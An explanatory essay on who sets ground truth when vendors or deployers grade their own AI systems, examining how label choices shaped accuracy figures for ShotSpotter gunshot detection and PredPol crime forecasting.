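# Who defines ground truth when the deployer also grades the system

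## What ground truth is and who gets to set it

Ground truth is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they train or score an AI system. The term has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s for measurements made on the ground to check what an aircraft or satellite recorded. In machine learning the term is mostly no longer literal, and the answers may come from a sensor, a panel of doctors, a court file or a crowd of online workers. "This system is 95% accurate" means that its output matched those answers 95 times in 100.

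Somebody has to choose the answers a system is graded against, and often it is the company that sells the system or the agency that bought it. Both have something to lose from a low score. The score depends on a series of earlier choices, most of them reasonable, and an organisation with an interest in the result can make each one in its own favour without cheating and still publish a true number.

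### The basic terms

An invented example introduces most of the terms. A water company buys sensors that raise an alert when the noise in a pipe resembles a leak. The firm that built the sensors is the developer, and also the vendor because it sells them. The water company is the deployer because it uses them. After each alert, a crew digs and records what it finds.

A label is the answer recorded for one case, here the crew's "leak" or "no leak". The label definition is the rule for what each label means and which cases count. For example, a "leak" could be any loss above one litre an hour within five metres of the alert. Label assignment is applying that rule to one case, as the crew does at each hole.

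An alert over a sound pipe is a false positive, and a leak that sets off no alert is a false negative. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, so if 80 of 100 alerts lead to a leak, precision is 80%. Recall is the share of leaks that the sensors catch, so if the district has 200 leaks and the sensors found those 80, recall is 40%. A sales brochure would probably include only the precision figure. Recall is much harder to establish because nobody digs where there was no alert.

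A proxy label is a recorded outcome used in place of the outcome of interest. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants to measure "employee quality" and uses past salary instead. This builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of a good worker.

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some cases because of an earlier decision. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out the same gap in child welfare, where agencies can observe a later placement in foster care only among the families they chose to investigate. A model trained on such records predicts something narrower than its users suppose. In the bail case, it learns how defendants behave when judges have chosen to release them, a problem that *Learning under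 selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes.

### The decisions behind a percentage

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. They write "a ground truth" to stress that any project could have ended up with a different one. Their diagram of the process covers where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the set of labels, and who labels the observations. There are about six steps from the first of these choices to the published result, and an interested party has some room to influence each one.

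Setting ground truth begins with deciding what to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that many systems claim to measure something that no one can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. The builders have to infer it from something they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions. Several American health-care models, for instance, used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. But patients who have trouble getting care also have lower costs. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. A company whose model predicts costs very well could publish correct accuracy figures for cost but label them as accuracy at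 predicting need.

The next step is defining the label. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss a firm that wants to measure how much demeaning text its language model produces. The firm must choose which social groups to cover and then which observable signs to count, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal. If the list of signs leaves out common slurs, a text full of slurs can score zero, so a firm could get a clean result just by keeping the list short.

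Högberg and colleagues describe a team building a terrain classifier for a European Mars rover. The score was 74% when images of the surface were sorted into 14 types of ground, and 92% when the same pixels were assigned to 5 coarser classes. (Both figures are mean intersection over union, which divides the pixels that the model and the human labellers both put in a class by the pixels that either put there, then averages across classes.) Högberg and colleagues attribute the 92% to a newly trained classifier, but the team's own conference abstract, Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues' *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (2020), reports both figures for the final run of the model, scored once on the full list and once with similar classes grouped. The eighteen-point gain therefore came from redrawing the categories. The model had mostly confused similar kinds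 of ground, and after grouping, those confusions no longer counted as errors.

That is fair if the rover can drive over everything in a group, because the lost distinctions then don't matter. If one member of the group would trap its wheels, the 92% leaves out the most important errors. The Mars team published both numbers, but a vendor could merge whichever classes its product mixes up and publish only the merged score.

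The choice of cases comes third, and here the room for manoeuvre can be large and nearly invisible. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, took 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases and trained models to predict which defendants would fail to appear. Of the defendants whom judges had denied bail, only 0.01% missed court, for the plain reason that they were in jail. The researchers tried five ways of handling the cases in which detention had settled the outcome:

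- keep the recorded label, "appeared";
- relabel them all "failed to appear", on the theory that the judge was right to worry;
- drop them;
- drop them and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- copy the outcome from the most similar released defendants.

Each method can be defended, but each rests on an assumption that no one can verify. Changing the method shifted the predictions more than changing the type of model did, but the evaluation scores on cases with a known outcome stayed between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. A reader who saw only the score could not tell which assumption the developer had made, even though that assumption could decide how the model rated a particular defendant.

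Someone then has to assign the labels. For the demeaning-text example, Wallach and colleagues list sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers, who cost least and may need the most training. Frontier AI developers increasingly use a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Even experts are inconsistent. Högberg and colleagues note that radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and with themselves on a second reading. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that an expert panel that knows the result of the test under study may overstate the test's accuracy, because the result influences the panel's verdict. Showing labellers an AI system's output before they decide, perhaps to save time, can inflate the system's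 score in the same way.

Labellers who disagree need adjudication, a way of deciding who is right. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* found that some panels talked until they agreed, some voted and some called in another expert, while many studies never reported their rule. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a newer method. The company asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports, and included hidden claims whose answers it already knew. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Amazon then let its own fact-checking model dispute the recorded answers. The model had to submit evidence, which an auditor compared with the original reasoning. If the model's case was stronger, the team corrected the answer key before scoring the model. After four rounds,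 accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%.

That is a real improvement, and it counts against never changing a key once a system has disagreed with it. But the system under test determined which answers were disputed, so a mistake it shared with the key would never come up. Without the hidden claims as a safeguard, a developer that copied the method could drift towards a key that simply matches its product's answers.

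The last things to set are the metric and the pass mark. About 3.8% of the defendants in the Pennsylvania data failed to appear. A program that predicted "will appear" for everyone would therefore be about 96% accurate, but its recall would be zero because it would identify none of the defendants who failed to appear. A developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that its system meets.

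### A thousand alerts

Undecided cases are common and can change a figure more than almost anything else. Suppose the leak sensors raise 1,000 alerts in a year. The crews find a leak at 400 and an intact pipe at 100. The other 500 stay undecided because the road was too busy to dig, the crew came three days late, or the paperwork is missing.

| Treatment of the 500 undecided alerts | Calculation | Precision |
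|---|---|---|
| Count them as right, since nobody showed them to be wrong | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Leave them out | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Dig at a random 50, find 15 leaks, apply that rate to all 500 | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Count them as wrong, since nobody found a leak | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

Only the random dig adds new information about the pipes, since the other three rows use the same crew reports. With a sample of 50, its estimate could be off by about six points either way, but that is still far better than having to choose between 40% and 90%. None of the four provides information about leaks the sensors missed.

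Real figures vary about as widely. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 American firearm examiners made 1,811 comparisons between spent cartridge cases, judging whether the same gun had fired both. For the 900 pairs fired by different guns, the examiners correctly ruled out a match in 572, wrongly declared one in 5, and answered "inconclusive" in 323. Their accuracy on these pairs was 99% if the inconclusive answers are left out and 64% if they are included. For pairs from the same gun, only 59 of 911 answers were inconclusive. An inconclusive answer was therefore some evidence that the guns differed, which would help a suspect, and a score that omits those answers discards that evidence.

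People with a stake in a forensic technique argue over which decisions count as correct. A critic accused a study of handwriting examiners of in effect counting inconclusive decisions as correct. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included FBI Laboratory staff, answered that the study counted these decisions as neither correct nor errors, and that it had published rates under several ways of treating them. Neither side had made an arithmetic mistake; they disagreed about how inconclusive decisions had been scored.

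Medical researchers have a conservative convention for these cases, called "intention to diagnose". As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains it, an unclear result counts as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. Stahlmann and colleagues caution that this rule, too, can bias the estimate substantially, so it works better as a lower bound than as a best guess. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, a test of ChatGPT on 300 cases, followed the convention and then used one extra table to show the results with the inconclusive answers removed. Many studies do less. Stahlmann and colleagues report that 40% of the studies of one type of heart scan left missing and inconclusive results out of the analysis, and that only a third of the diagnostic studies in reviews from 2005 to 2011 had properly reported how they dealt with inconclusive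 results.

### Why "constructed" does not mean "arbitrary"

Högberg and colleagues hold that a ground truth is reliable in some contexts and unreliable in others, and they ask researchers to build several for the same problem and compare the results. Even if every ground truth is a construction, they do not conclude that all are equally good or that a vendor's version deserves the same respect as any other.

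The firearm study also shows a limit to their claim. Guyll and colleagues knew which pairs of cartridge cases came from the same gun, and that fact didn't depend on anyone's judgment. They still had to choose which guns to use, which examiners to recruit, and how to treat "inconclusive" answers. Many ground truths include facts of this kind, but others, such as "demeaning" or "effective teacher", depend mostly on judgment.

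Even soft kinds of ground truth can fail a test. Jacobs and Wallach borrow two tests from the social sciences. One is reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. A model that estimated teaching quality from pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else.

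Validity is whether a measure captures the right thing, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. The checks include whether the measure covers the whole concept, agrees with other sound measures, and predicts what it should, as well as what happens to people when an institution relies on it. Agreement can mislead, though. Two risk scores that both use arrest as a stand-in for offending will tend to agree, but that is no reason to trust either.

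Some of these tests take little effort. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that a person paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach observe that the developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking whether the income changed.

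### Who holds which decision

At least four parties have an interest in the water company's percentage. The vendor wants to renew the contract, and it knows the sensors best. The deployer wants to find leaks, but it also wants the public money it spent to have been well spent. An outside auditor checks the claim, with whatever access and fee the contract allows. The affected person is the householder whose cellar floods or whose street the crew digs up needlessly, and who will probably never see a label.

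There are reasons to let companies do some of the measuring. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a review of AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, found that companies' own assessments benefit from better access to the relevant material and were then more mature than outside ones. It still judged them unlikely to be enough, and quoted the engineers' association IEEE, which called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". Affected people are in the weakest position. Steging and Zbiegień point out that a defendant cannot rebut a label a statistician has filled in, because no one can prove what the defendant would have done if released.

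Bringing in an outsider helps only if the outsider controls the right decision. Suppose the water company hires an independent auditor to recheck all 1,000 alerts, under a contract that counts an alert as wrong only if a crew found a sound pipe. The auditor reads every report carefully and arrives at 90%. The auditor assigned the labels independently but had to use the vendor's definition, under which none of the 500 undecided alerts could count as wrong.

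A regulator could instead write the definition, require digs at a random sample of the undecided alerts, and leave the labeling to the vendor's staff. The staff could still label borderline cases in the vendor's favor, but anyone who had the rule and the crew reports could check their work. Wallach and colleagues make a related case for separating the two jobs. They argue that policymakers, users and the people a system affects can debate a definition in plain words, but few of them can find the same choice inside a classifier or a scoring script.

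## ShotSpotter: an accuracy rate built from customers' complaints

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones that detects gunfire and alerts the police. Its maker, ShotSpotter, Inc., which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, says more than 180 American cities use it. Officers who answer the alerts often find nothing, either because nobody fired a gun or because the shot left no trace. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, a figure that depends heavily on how it counts the alerts where officers find nothing.

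### From a loud noise to a police alert

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, describes how the system works. Sensors across a neighbourhood pick up loud, sudden sounds. Software locates a sound by comparing data from several sensors, and a cloud service discards sounds that are clearly not gunshots. An employee at one of two review centres then listens to the recording, checks whether the waveform looks like gunfire, and either publishes the incident or dismisses it. The company aims to finish this process within 60 seconds. The police receive a location and a number of shots, and officers drive there to look for casings, victims and witnesses.

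The company dismisses most activations without alerting police. *FY21*, an evaluation of the system in St. Louis by Mares, Murphy and Maier, counts 68,010 alerts that the city's police received between January 2021 and September 2025, and another 168,554 activations that the company dismissed.

An alert can get two labels. The reviewer assigns one in under a minute from the sound alone, and officers may assign another from what they find in the street.

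### How the company reaches 97%

The company bases its accuracy figure on the reviewer's label, which it changes only after a complaint. A police department can report a possible error if it believes an alert was wrong or learns of a shooting the system missed. The company then reviews the incident and decides whether an error occurred. It may conclude that it published an alert when there was no gunfire, detected gunfire but dismissed it, missed the gunfire altogether, or put the location more than 25 metres off. It may also reject the report because the client was mistaken or because the system is not designed to catch that kind of shot, such as one fired indoors.

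A ShotSpotter alert in effect counts as correct unless a client complains about it and the company agrees with the complaint. An officer who searches a dark street and finds nothing has no proof that there was no shot. The officer therefore has little to report, and the alert stays in the company's records as gunfire.

On this basis Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy of 97.69% for 2019 to 2021, with a false-positive rate of 0.36%. The company published 672,496 alerts in those years, so the false-positive rate implies only about 2,400 accepted false alarms across all its clients. Nothing suggests the arithmetic is wrong, but all the data came from the company. Edgeworth checked the rates by comparing the company's monthly client scorecards with its underlying records and recalculating. It does not describe sampling alerts to find out whether anyone had fired a gun.

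Edgeworth recognised that the figure depends on how diligently clients report errors, and it tested how much this mattered. It identified the clients that reported the fewest potential errors per alert, using first the 5th percentile and then the 10th as the cutoff. In one test, it removed the clients at or below the cutoff from the data. In another, it kept them but assumed that they had reported at the same rate as the client at the cutoff, and counted all the added reports as false alarms. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time, and Edgeworth concluded that differences in reporting did not matter much.

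This test can detect a few unusually lax clients but not underreporting common to all of them. Suppose 100 cities each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are fireworks. The cities report an average of 20 false alarms each, and the ten that report the fewest report five or fewer. The company accepts every report and calculates a false-positive rate of 2%, when the true rate is 30%. Raising those ten cities to five reports each adds at most 50 false alarms to 100,000 alerts, which raises the rate by at most 0.05 points. About 28,000 false alarms are still left out because no city reported them.

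Edgeworth's own results contain a small hint of the problem. Measured accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39% to 96.65% when the analysis included only clients above the 10th percentile for complaints, and it fell in the other two years as well. A harder test would have started with the clients that check their alerts most carefully.

Police can also test a detector without relying on complaints, by firing guns at known places and times and seeing which shots it reports. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) describes such a test by the Pittsburgh police, although its authors work for ShotSpotter and own a share of it. A live-fire test can measure how many shots the sensors detect and how well they locate them, but not how often fireworks set off an alert on an ordinary night.

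### New York's contract formula

New York's police department first signed up for ShotSpotter in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023. When it renewed the contract in 2021, it added a performance standard. The company had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, leaving aside guns with silencers and very small calibres, and locate it to within 25 metres. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, sets out the formula that the two parties used to check this:

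score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

The police tell the company about both missed incidents and false negatives. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors did not detect. In this contract, a false negative is a shooting that the sensors detected but that the software or a reviewer dismissed.

The formula resembles recall, but it counts all published alerts, where recall counts only the correct ones. A false alarm therefore adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises the score. The figures for Manhattan in January 2022 show how much this can matter.

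| Manhattan, January 2022 | Alerts counted | Missed incidents | False negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 102 | 18 | 2 | 102/122 = 84% |
| With 100 extra false alerts | 202 | 18 | 2 | 202/222 = 91% |
| If only confirmed alerts counted, and police had confirmed one in five | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20/40 = 50% |

With 100 more false alarms, the company would have gone from missing the 90% target to meeting it. (The target took effect only in March 2022, but the auditors applied the formula to the whole year.)

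The last row of the table corrects a second flaw in the formula, which counts a missed shooting against the company only if the police have confirmed it, but counts an alert in the company's favour without any confirmation. The 50% is an illustration, since the auditors did not publish the number of confirmed alerts for that month. In the months they did examine, the highest confirmation rate was one in five.

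If the score for a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. For Manhattan that is $23,173, according to a letter from SoundThinking (2024) to the Comptroller. The contract the police signed sets no penalty for false alarms, so the company's score could improve as its product got worse. In a press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the New York City Comptroller's office argued that these terms give the company a significant incentive to over-report. The office offered no evidence that reviewers had acted on the incentive, and a police department that tires of pointless trips can cancel.

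### The 771 alerts that nobody could settle

The auditors then looked at the 940 alerts police responded to in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and could not confirm the other 771.

Precision is 13% (122 of 940) if the unconfirmed alerts count as wrong, 95% (893 of 940) if they count as right, and 72% (122 of 169) if they are left out. The company's national figure is close to the 95% because the company also counts an alert as right unless somebody shows otherwise.

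The 47 unfounded alerts alone make up 5% of the month's total, about 14 times the 0.36% false-positive rate that Edgeworth's audit reported. The places and years differ, which may explain part of the gap. But such a gap would also arise if officers seldom filed error reports about firecrackers.

The rule for "confirmed" is also biased against gunfire that nobody reports, because officers will find those alerts hardest to confirm. Catching such gunfire is the system's main selling point. Officers could confirm an alert with a weapon, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness, a victim, an arrest on the spot or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching 911 call.

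The audit report distinguishes "unconfirmed" alerts from "unfounded" ones, but the Comptroller's press release eight months later combined them. In it, Brad Lander, then Comptroller, said that false positives sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure is 818 of the 940 alerts, which counts all 771 unconfirmed alerts as false alarms. Lander had no financial stake in the answer, but he still classified the doubtful cases in the way that suited his argument.

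### What the police and the company replied

The police department rejected the use of confirmed shootings to measure the system, arguing mainly that a search of the street can't settle whether someone fired a gun. A revolver keeps its casings, and casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay in the car. Most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers struggle to search the ground and have little access to private cameras. Detectives follow up the great majority of alerts, but the department does not relabel an alert if they find something. The department said that it was open to a better standard and that the auditors had not proposed one.

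SoundThinking points out in its letter that shooters pick up casings because police can trace them, wounded people flee, and witnesses often refuse to talk. It argues that the absence of evidence of a shooting "isn't evidence of absence". The company attached recordings of what it considers unmistakable gunfire, all from incidents that the police had not classed as confirmed.

The company also argues in the letter that the auditors measured the wrong thing. It says the system is meant to get help to shootings quickly, including the many that nobody reports. It cites a 2018 police report that 75 to 80% of gunfire in New York is never reported to 911, and a federal estimate that a badly wounded person can bleed to death in three to five minutes. Pittsburgh counted 13 shooting victims in two years whom first responders learned about only through ShotSpotter. Ersie Joyner, a retired Oakland police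 captain who survived 22 gunshot wounds, has called the system key to his survival. The auditors themselves found that officers responding to alerts arrived 98 seconds sooner, on average, than those responding to 911 calls about shots outdoors. The police think the real advantage is larger, because people hesitate before they call. If the system saves lives this way, it may be worth sending officers on many fruitless trips.

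The point about missing casings is correct, so the lack of confirmation doesn't show that all 771 alerts were false. The 97% figure is also unsupported, because it counts such alerts as correct on no better evidence. The attached recordings establish that some unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, but the company chose the recordings, so they can't be used to estimate how many were. A random sample of the unconfirmed recordings would be much more useful, especially if listeners with no stake in the result judged them alongside recordings of known gunshots and fireworks. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation to run this test. Ramjee and Wong (2026), two researchers who have studied the system in Detroit, note that the company considers the raw audio proprietary.

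Some of the evidence for the claim about unreported gunfire is circular. Edgeworth's report opens with an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported. Brookings based that estimate on ShotSpotter data. When a firework sets off an alert, nobody is likely to call 911 about a shooting, so an estimate like this can count the false alarm as an unreported shooting.

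The claim about speed is stronger because it is based on recorded times. Speed makes the correct alerts more valuable, but it doesn't show how many alerts are correct.

The police department chose to keep the system for three more years at about $21.8 million. In February 2025 the Comptroller sent the renewal back, but on procedural grounds unrelated to the audit.

### Counts from other cities

San José, California, required its police to publish accuracy figures for a gunshot detector it was testing from Flock Safety, a ShotSpotter rival. It appeared to be the only American city with such a requirement, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). The system raised 123 alerts in its first four months. According to data released by the city's Digital Privacy Office, 50% were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false alarms. After Flock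 recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81% of alerts were confirmed gunfire, 7% were false alarms, and 12% remained undetermined.

Only 12% of the later alerts were undecided, against 82% in New York, so the treatment of doubtful cases hardly matters: precision was between 81% and 93%, depending on how they are counted. The San José result also weakens the argument that officers can rarely confirm gunfire, although differences between the cities, their police and the two products could explain some of the contrast. The percentages don't include shots the sensors missed, and a recalibration that cuts false alarms can also cause more misses.

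Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired researchers at Duke University's law school to evaluate ShotSpotter. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) relied on the "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook". Responding officers enter the workbook's labels in the vendor's software. It has fields for casings, weapons, victims, witnesses and arrests, but none for whether anyone had fired a gun.

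Gettleman and Kendall treated an alert as confirmed if officers had recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report. By that rule, officers had confirmed 183 of the 771 alerts that came without a 911 call (24%) and 137 of the 204 that came with one (67%). The researchers declined to call this an accuracy rate because they could not tell a false alarm from a real shot that left no trace.

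They also had no equivalent workbook for 911 calls, so they could not establish whether residents recognise gunfire any better than ShotSpotter does. In a rough comparison, about 18% of ShotSpotter alerts without a 911 call led to a police incident number, the same share as for 911 calls without an alert. But only 1.5% of those alerts matched a recorded crime against a person, compared with 5.8% of the calls. Officers set off more than two minutes sooner after an alert than after a call.

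In St. Louis the labels came from police records, and two of the evaluation's three authors, Murphy and Maier, work for the police department. They and Mares, a university criminologist, took a police complaint number to mean that someone had fired a gun. At the first response, 4.21% of incidents reported only by ShotSpotter received a complaint number, compared with 6.27% of incidents reported only by "shots fired" calls. The evaluation also reports that about 28% of all ShotSpotter incidents in the city yielded evidence when follow-up investigations are included.

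That 28% is a mistake, because it adds two percentages with different bases, 6.08% of 50,371 incidents at the first response and 22.2% of the 16,729 follow-up investigations. The underlying counts, 3,062 and 3,713, together make up about 13% of the incidents. The rate was close to 28% in the one new zone where the police followed up almost every alert, so 28% may be a fair guess at what a full search of the city would find. If so, the difference between 13% and 28% would come from how thoroughly the police searched, not from any change in the detector.

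Mares and colleagues also state that the system produces few false positives, but they never count them. Their best evidence concerns missed shots. They checked 144 outdoor homicides, which are on record whether or not ShotSpotter raised an alert, and found a matching alert for 94, or 65%. For another 19, they found a matching activation that the company had dismissed as something other than gunfire. They consider the 65% conservative because police records of times and places are imprecise. Neither the vendor nor its reviewers had any say in these labels, and the result is well below the 90% that New York's contract required. The dismissed activations are also evidence against the suspicion that reviewers inflate the number of alerts, at least in St. Louis.

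Detroit's police publish the time and place of each alert but not what officers found. Ramjee and Wong's team obtained the outcomes for the first deployment through a public records request. Of 5,853 alerts, 798 (14%) led to the recovery of a firearm and two led to an arrest. Wong does not think arrests are a good measure of success, and neither figure measures accuracy. Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) used SoundThinking's own data for 2024 and 2025, which showed that officers recovered casings in just over 12% of 24,225 incidents.

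Other Detroit figures are inconsistent. At one council session, the police chief credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, and at another with 78. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*, which argues that critics hold an alert system to "the wrong standard", claims 373 for 2024. It also says about 90% of Detroit gunfire brings no 911 call. The police chief's Detroit Free Press article, *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026), says only 24.5% of alerts in 2025 had no matching call. The first percentage is a share of gunfire and the second a share of alerts, but they should be close if the sensors catch most gunfire, reported or not. Either the sensors miss most unreported shots, or at least one figure is wrong, or SoundThinking and the police matched calls to alerts in very different ways.

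Michigan Advance asked the Detroit police for the case status of ShotSpotter incidents and was still waiting nearly two weeks after the legal deadline. In June 2026 the city council voted five to four to renew the contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026).

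## PredPol: crime forecasts checked against police records

PredPol was a program that told police each day which streets to patrol. Its maker, also called PredPol, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took on its customers. Between 2018 and 2021 the company sent American police more than 5.9 million forecasts, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). (The Markup is a news site that investigates technology.)

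A crime forecast is harder to check than a gunshot detector, which has no effect on whether someone has just fired a gun. Officers who act on a forecast may prevent the crime, or may find and record offences they would otherwise have missed.

### From crime reports to patrol boxes

Place-based crime forecasting starts with reports of past crimes and ends with a list of small areas to patrol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the model behind PredPol. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres on a side, about the size of a block, and estimates a crime rate for each:

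rate in box n at time t = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's usual rate over the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime in the box. Here tᵢ is the time of the crime, θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how fast it fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. Suppose a box averages one crime every 100 days, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day. A burglary there triples the expected rate, from 0.01 to 0.03 crimes a day, and about half of the increase is gone after a week. In the trials, the software ranked all the boxes and printed the top 20 on a map for officers to take on patrol.

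Scoring the forecast means comparing its boxes with later crime reports, so police records are both the input and the standard for checking the output. If victims on some street never call the police, their burglaries are missing from both, and a forecast that ignores the street scores no worse. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that PredPol in effect predicts where people will report crimes or police will discover them, which may differ from where crimes happen.

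### The company's founders test their model

Five of the seven researchers on the 2015 trials disclosed that they held stock in PredPol, and two of those five, Mohler and Brantingham, had founded the company. The remaining two researchers worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, which hosted the trials.

The researchers' accuracy test compared the model with professional crime analysts. In two divisions of Kent, in England, the model and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift for 58 days, and the police did not send officers to either set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers patrolled one set each day, and the researchers scored the other. They counted a success only if a reported crime fell strictly inside a box.

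| Division | Model | Analyst | Map of the past 7 days' crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 crimes (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 38 of 615 (6.2%) | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 20 of 576 (3.5%) | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 27 of 933 (2.9%) | 1.0% |

These percentages measure recall. The model beat the analysts everywhere, and the study defined success more strictly than a vendor might have chosen to. An outside database, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, rates the study "Very Rigorous".

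The analysts may have been a weak benchmark, though. In Southwest, counting the previous week's crimes did at least as well as the analyst. The model used a year of data, and 62% of its boxes there were the same a month later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Much of its advantage could have come from repeatedly choosing the blocks with the most crime that year. Comparing it with a map of the past year's crimes would have tested that, but the only crime maps the researchers scored covered the past three and seven days. They do cite earlier work by Mohler in which a related model beat long-term maps of homicide in Chicago.

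Mohler and colleagues also report an accuracy index, the share of crimes caught divided by the share of land covered. The model scored 85.2 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest. Maidstone is more than ten times as large, so 20 boxes cover a far smaller share of it, and any method that avoids places with little crime will score high. They accept that an area's size affects the index and advise comparing methods only within the same area.

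The paper does not report precision, but it can be calculated from the paper's figures. In Southwest, the model chose 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or 4,680 in all, and correctly predicted 46 crimes, about one for every 100 boxes.

### The 7.4% fall in crime

In the second part of the study, officers in three Los Angeles divisions used the forecasts over 510 days. Each day a random draw decided whether they received the model's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The published tables contain enough data to work out whether crime was lower on the days with the model's map.

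| Division | Crimes per day, model's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 (346 in 62 days) | 5.60 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (611 in 70 days) | 8.93 (732 in 82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.38 (981 in 117 days) | 8.43 (986 in 117 days) |

Crime was about 1% lower on the model's days, a difference well within chance. The 7.4% reduction that Mohler and colleagues report in their summary comes from a different comparison. For the days with the model's map, they looked at how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes. Each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of the 58 they would expect if no officer had entered a box.

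The researchers did not randomise how many minutes officers spent in the boxes. Officers were told to visit the boxes when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with many burglaries. High crime would then coincide with little box patrol, so the patrols would appear to reduce crime even if they deterred no one. The estimated effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large as for PredPol's and not statistically significant, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference between them could also be chance. The researchers' projected saving of $17 million a year for Los Angeles uses the same baseline of no patrol in the boxes, which was not the city's previous practice.

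### Why nobody can score a patrolled box

If the software flags a block for burglary, an officer spends half an hour there, and no one reports a burglary, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have scared the burglar away. The records look the same in both cases. If a burglary does occur, the forecast was right and the patrol failed. A police force or vendor can therefore report a success either way, by crediting the forecast when there is a crime and the patrol when there isn't.

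In the 2015 study, when officers patrolled the model's boxes in Southwest, 3.9% of crimes fell inside them, down from 4.7% in the unpatrolled test. Mohler and colleagues had expected patrols to suppress crime there, and they interpreted the lower rate accordingly. A higher rate would have looked like better forecasting. The difference is 38 crimes instead of 46, which could easily be chance. But the researchers at least had an unpatrolled test for comparison, which police forces that use these products seldom have.

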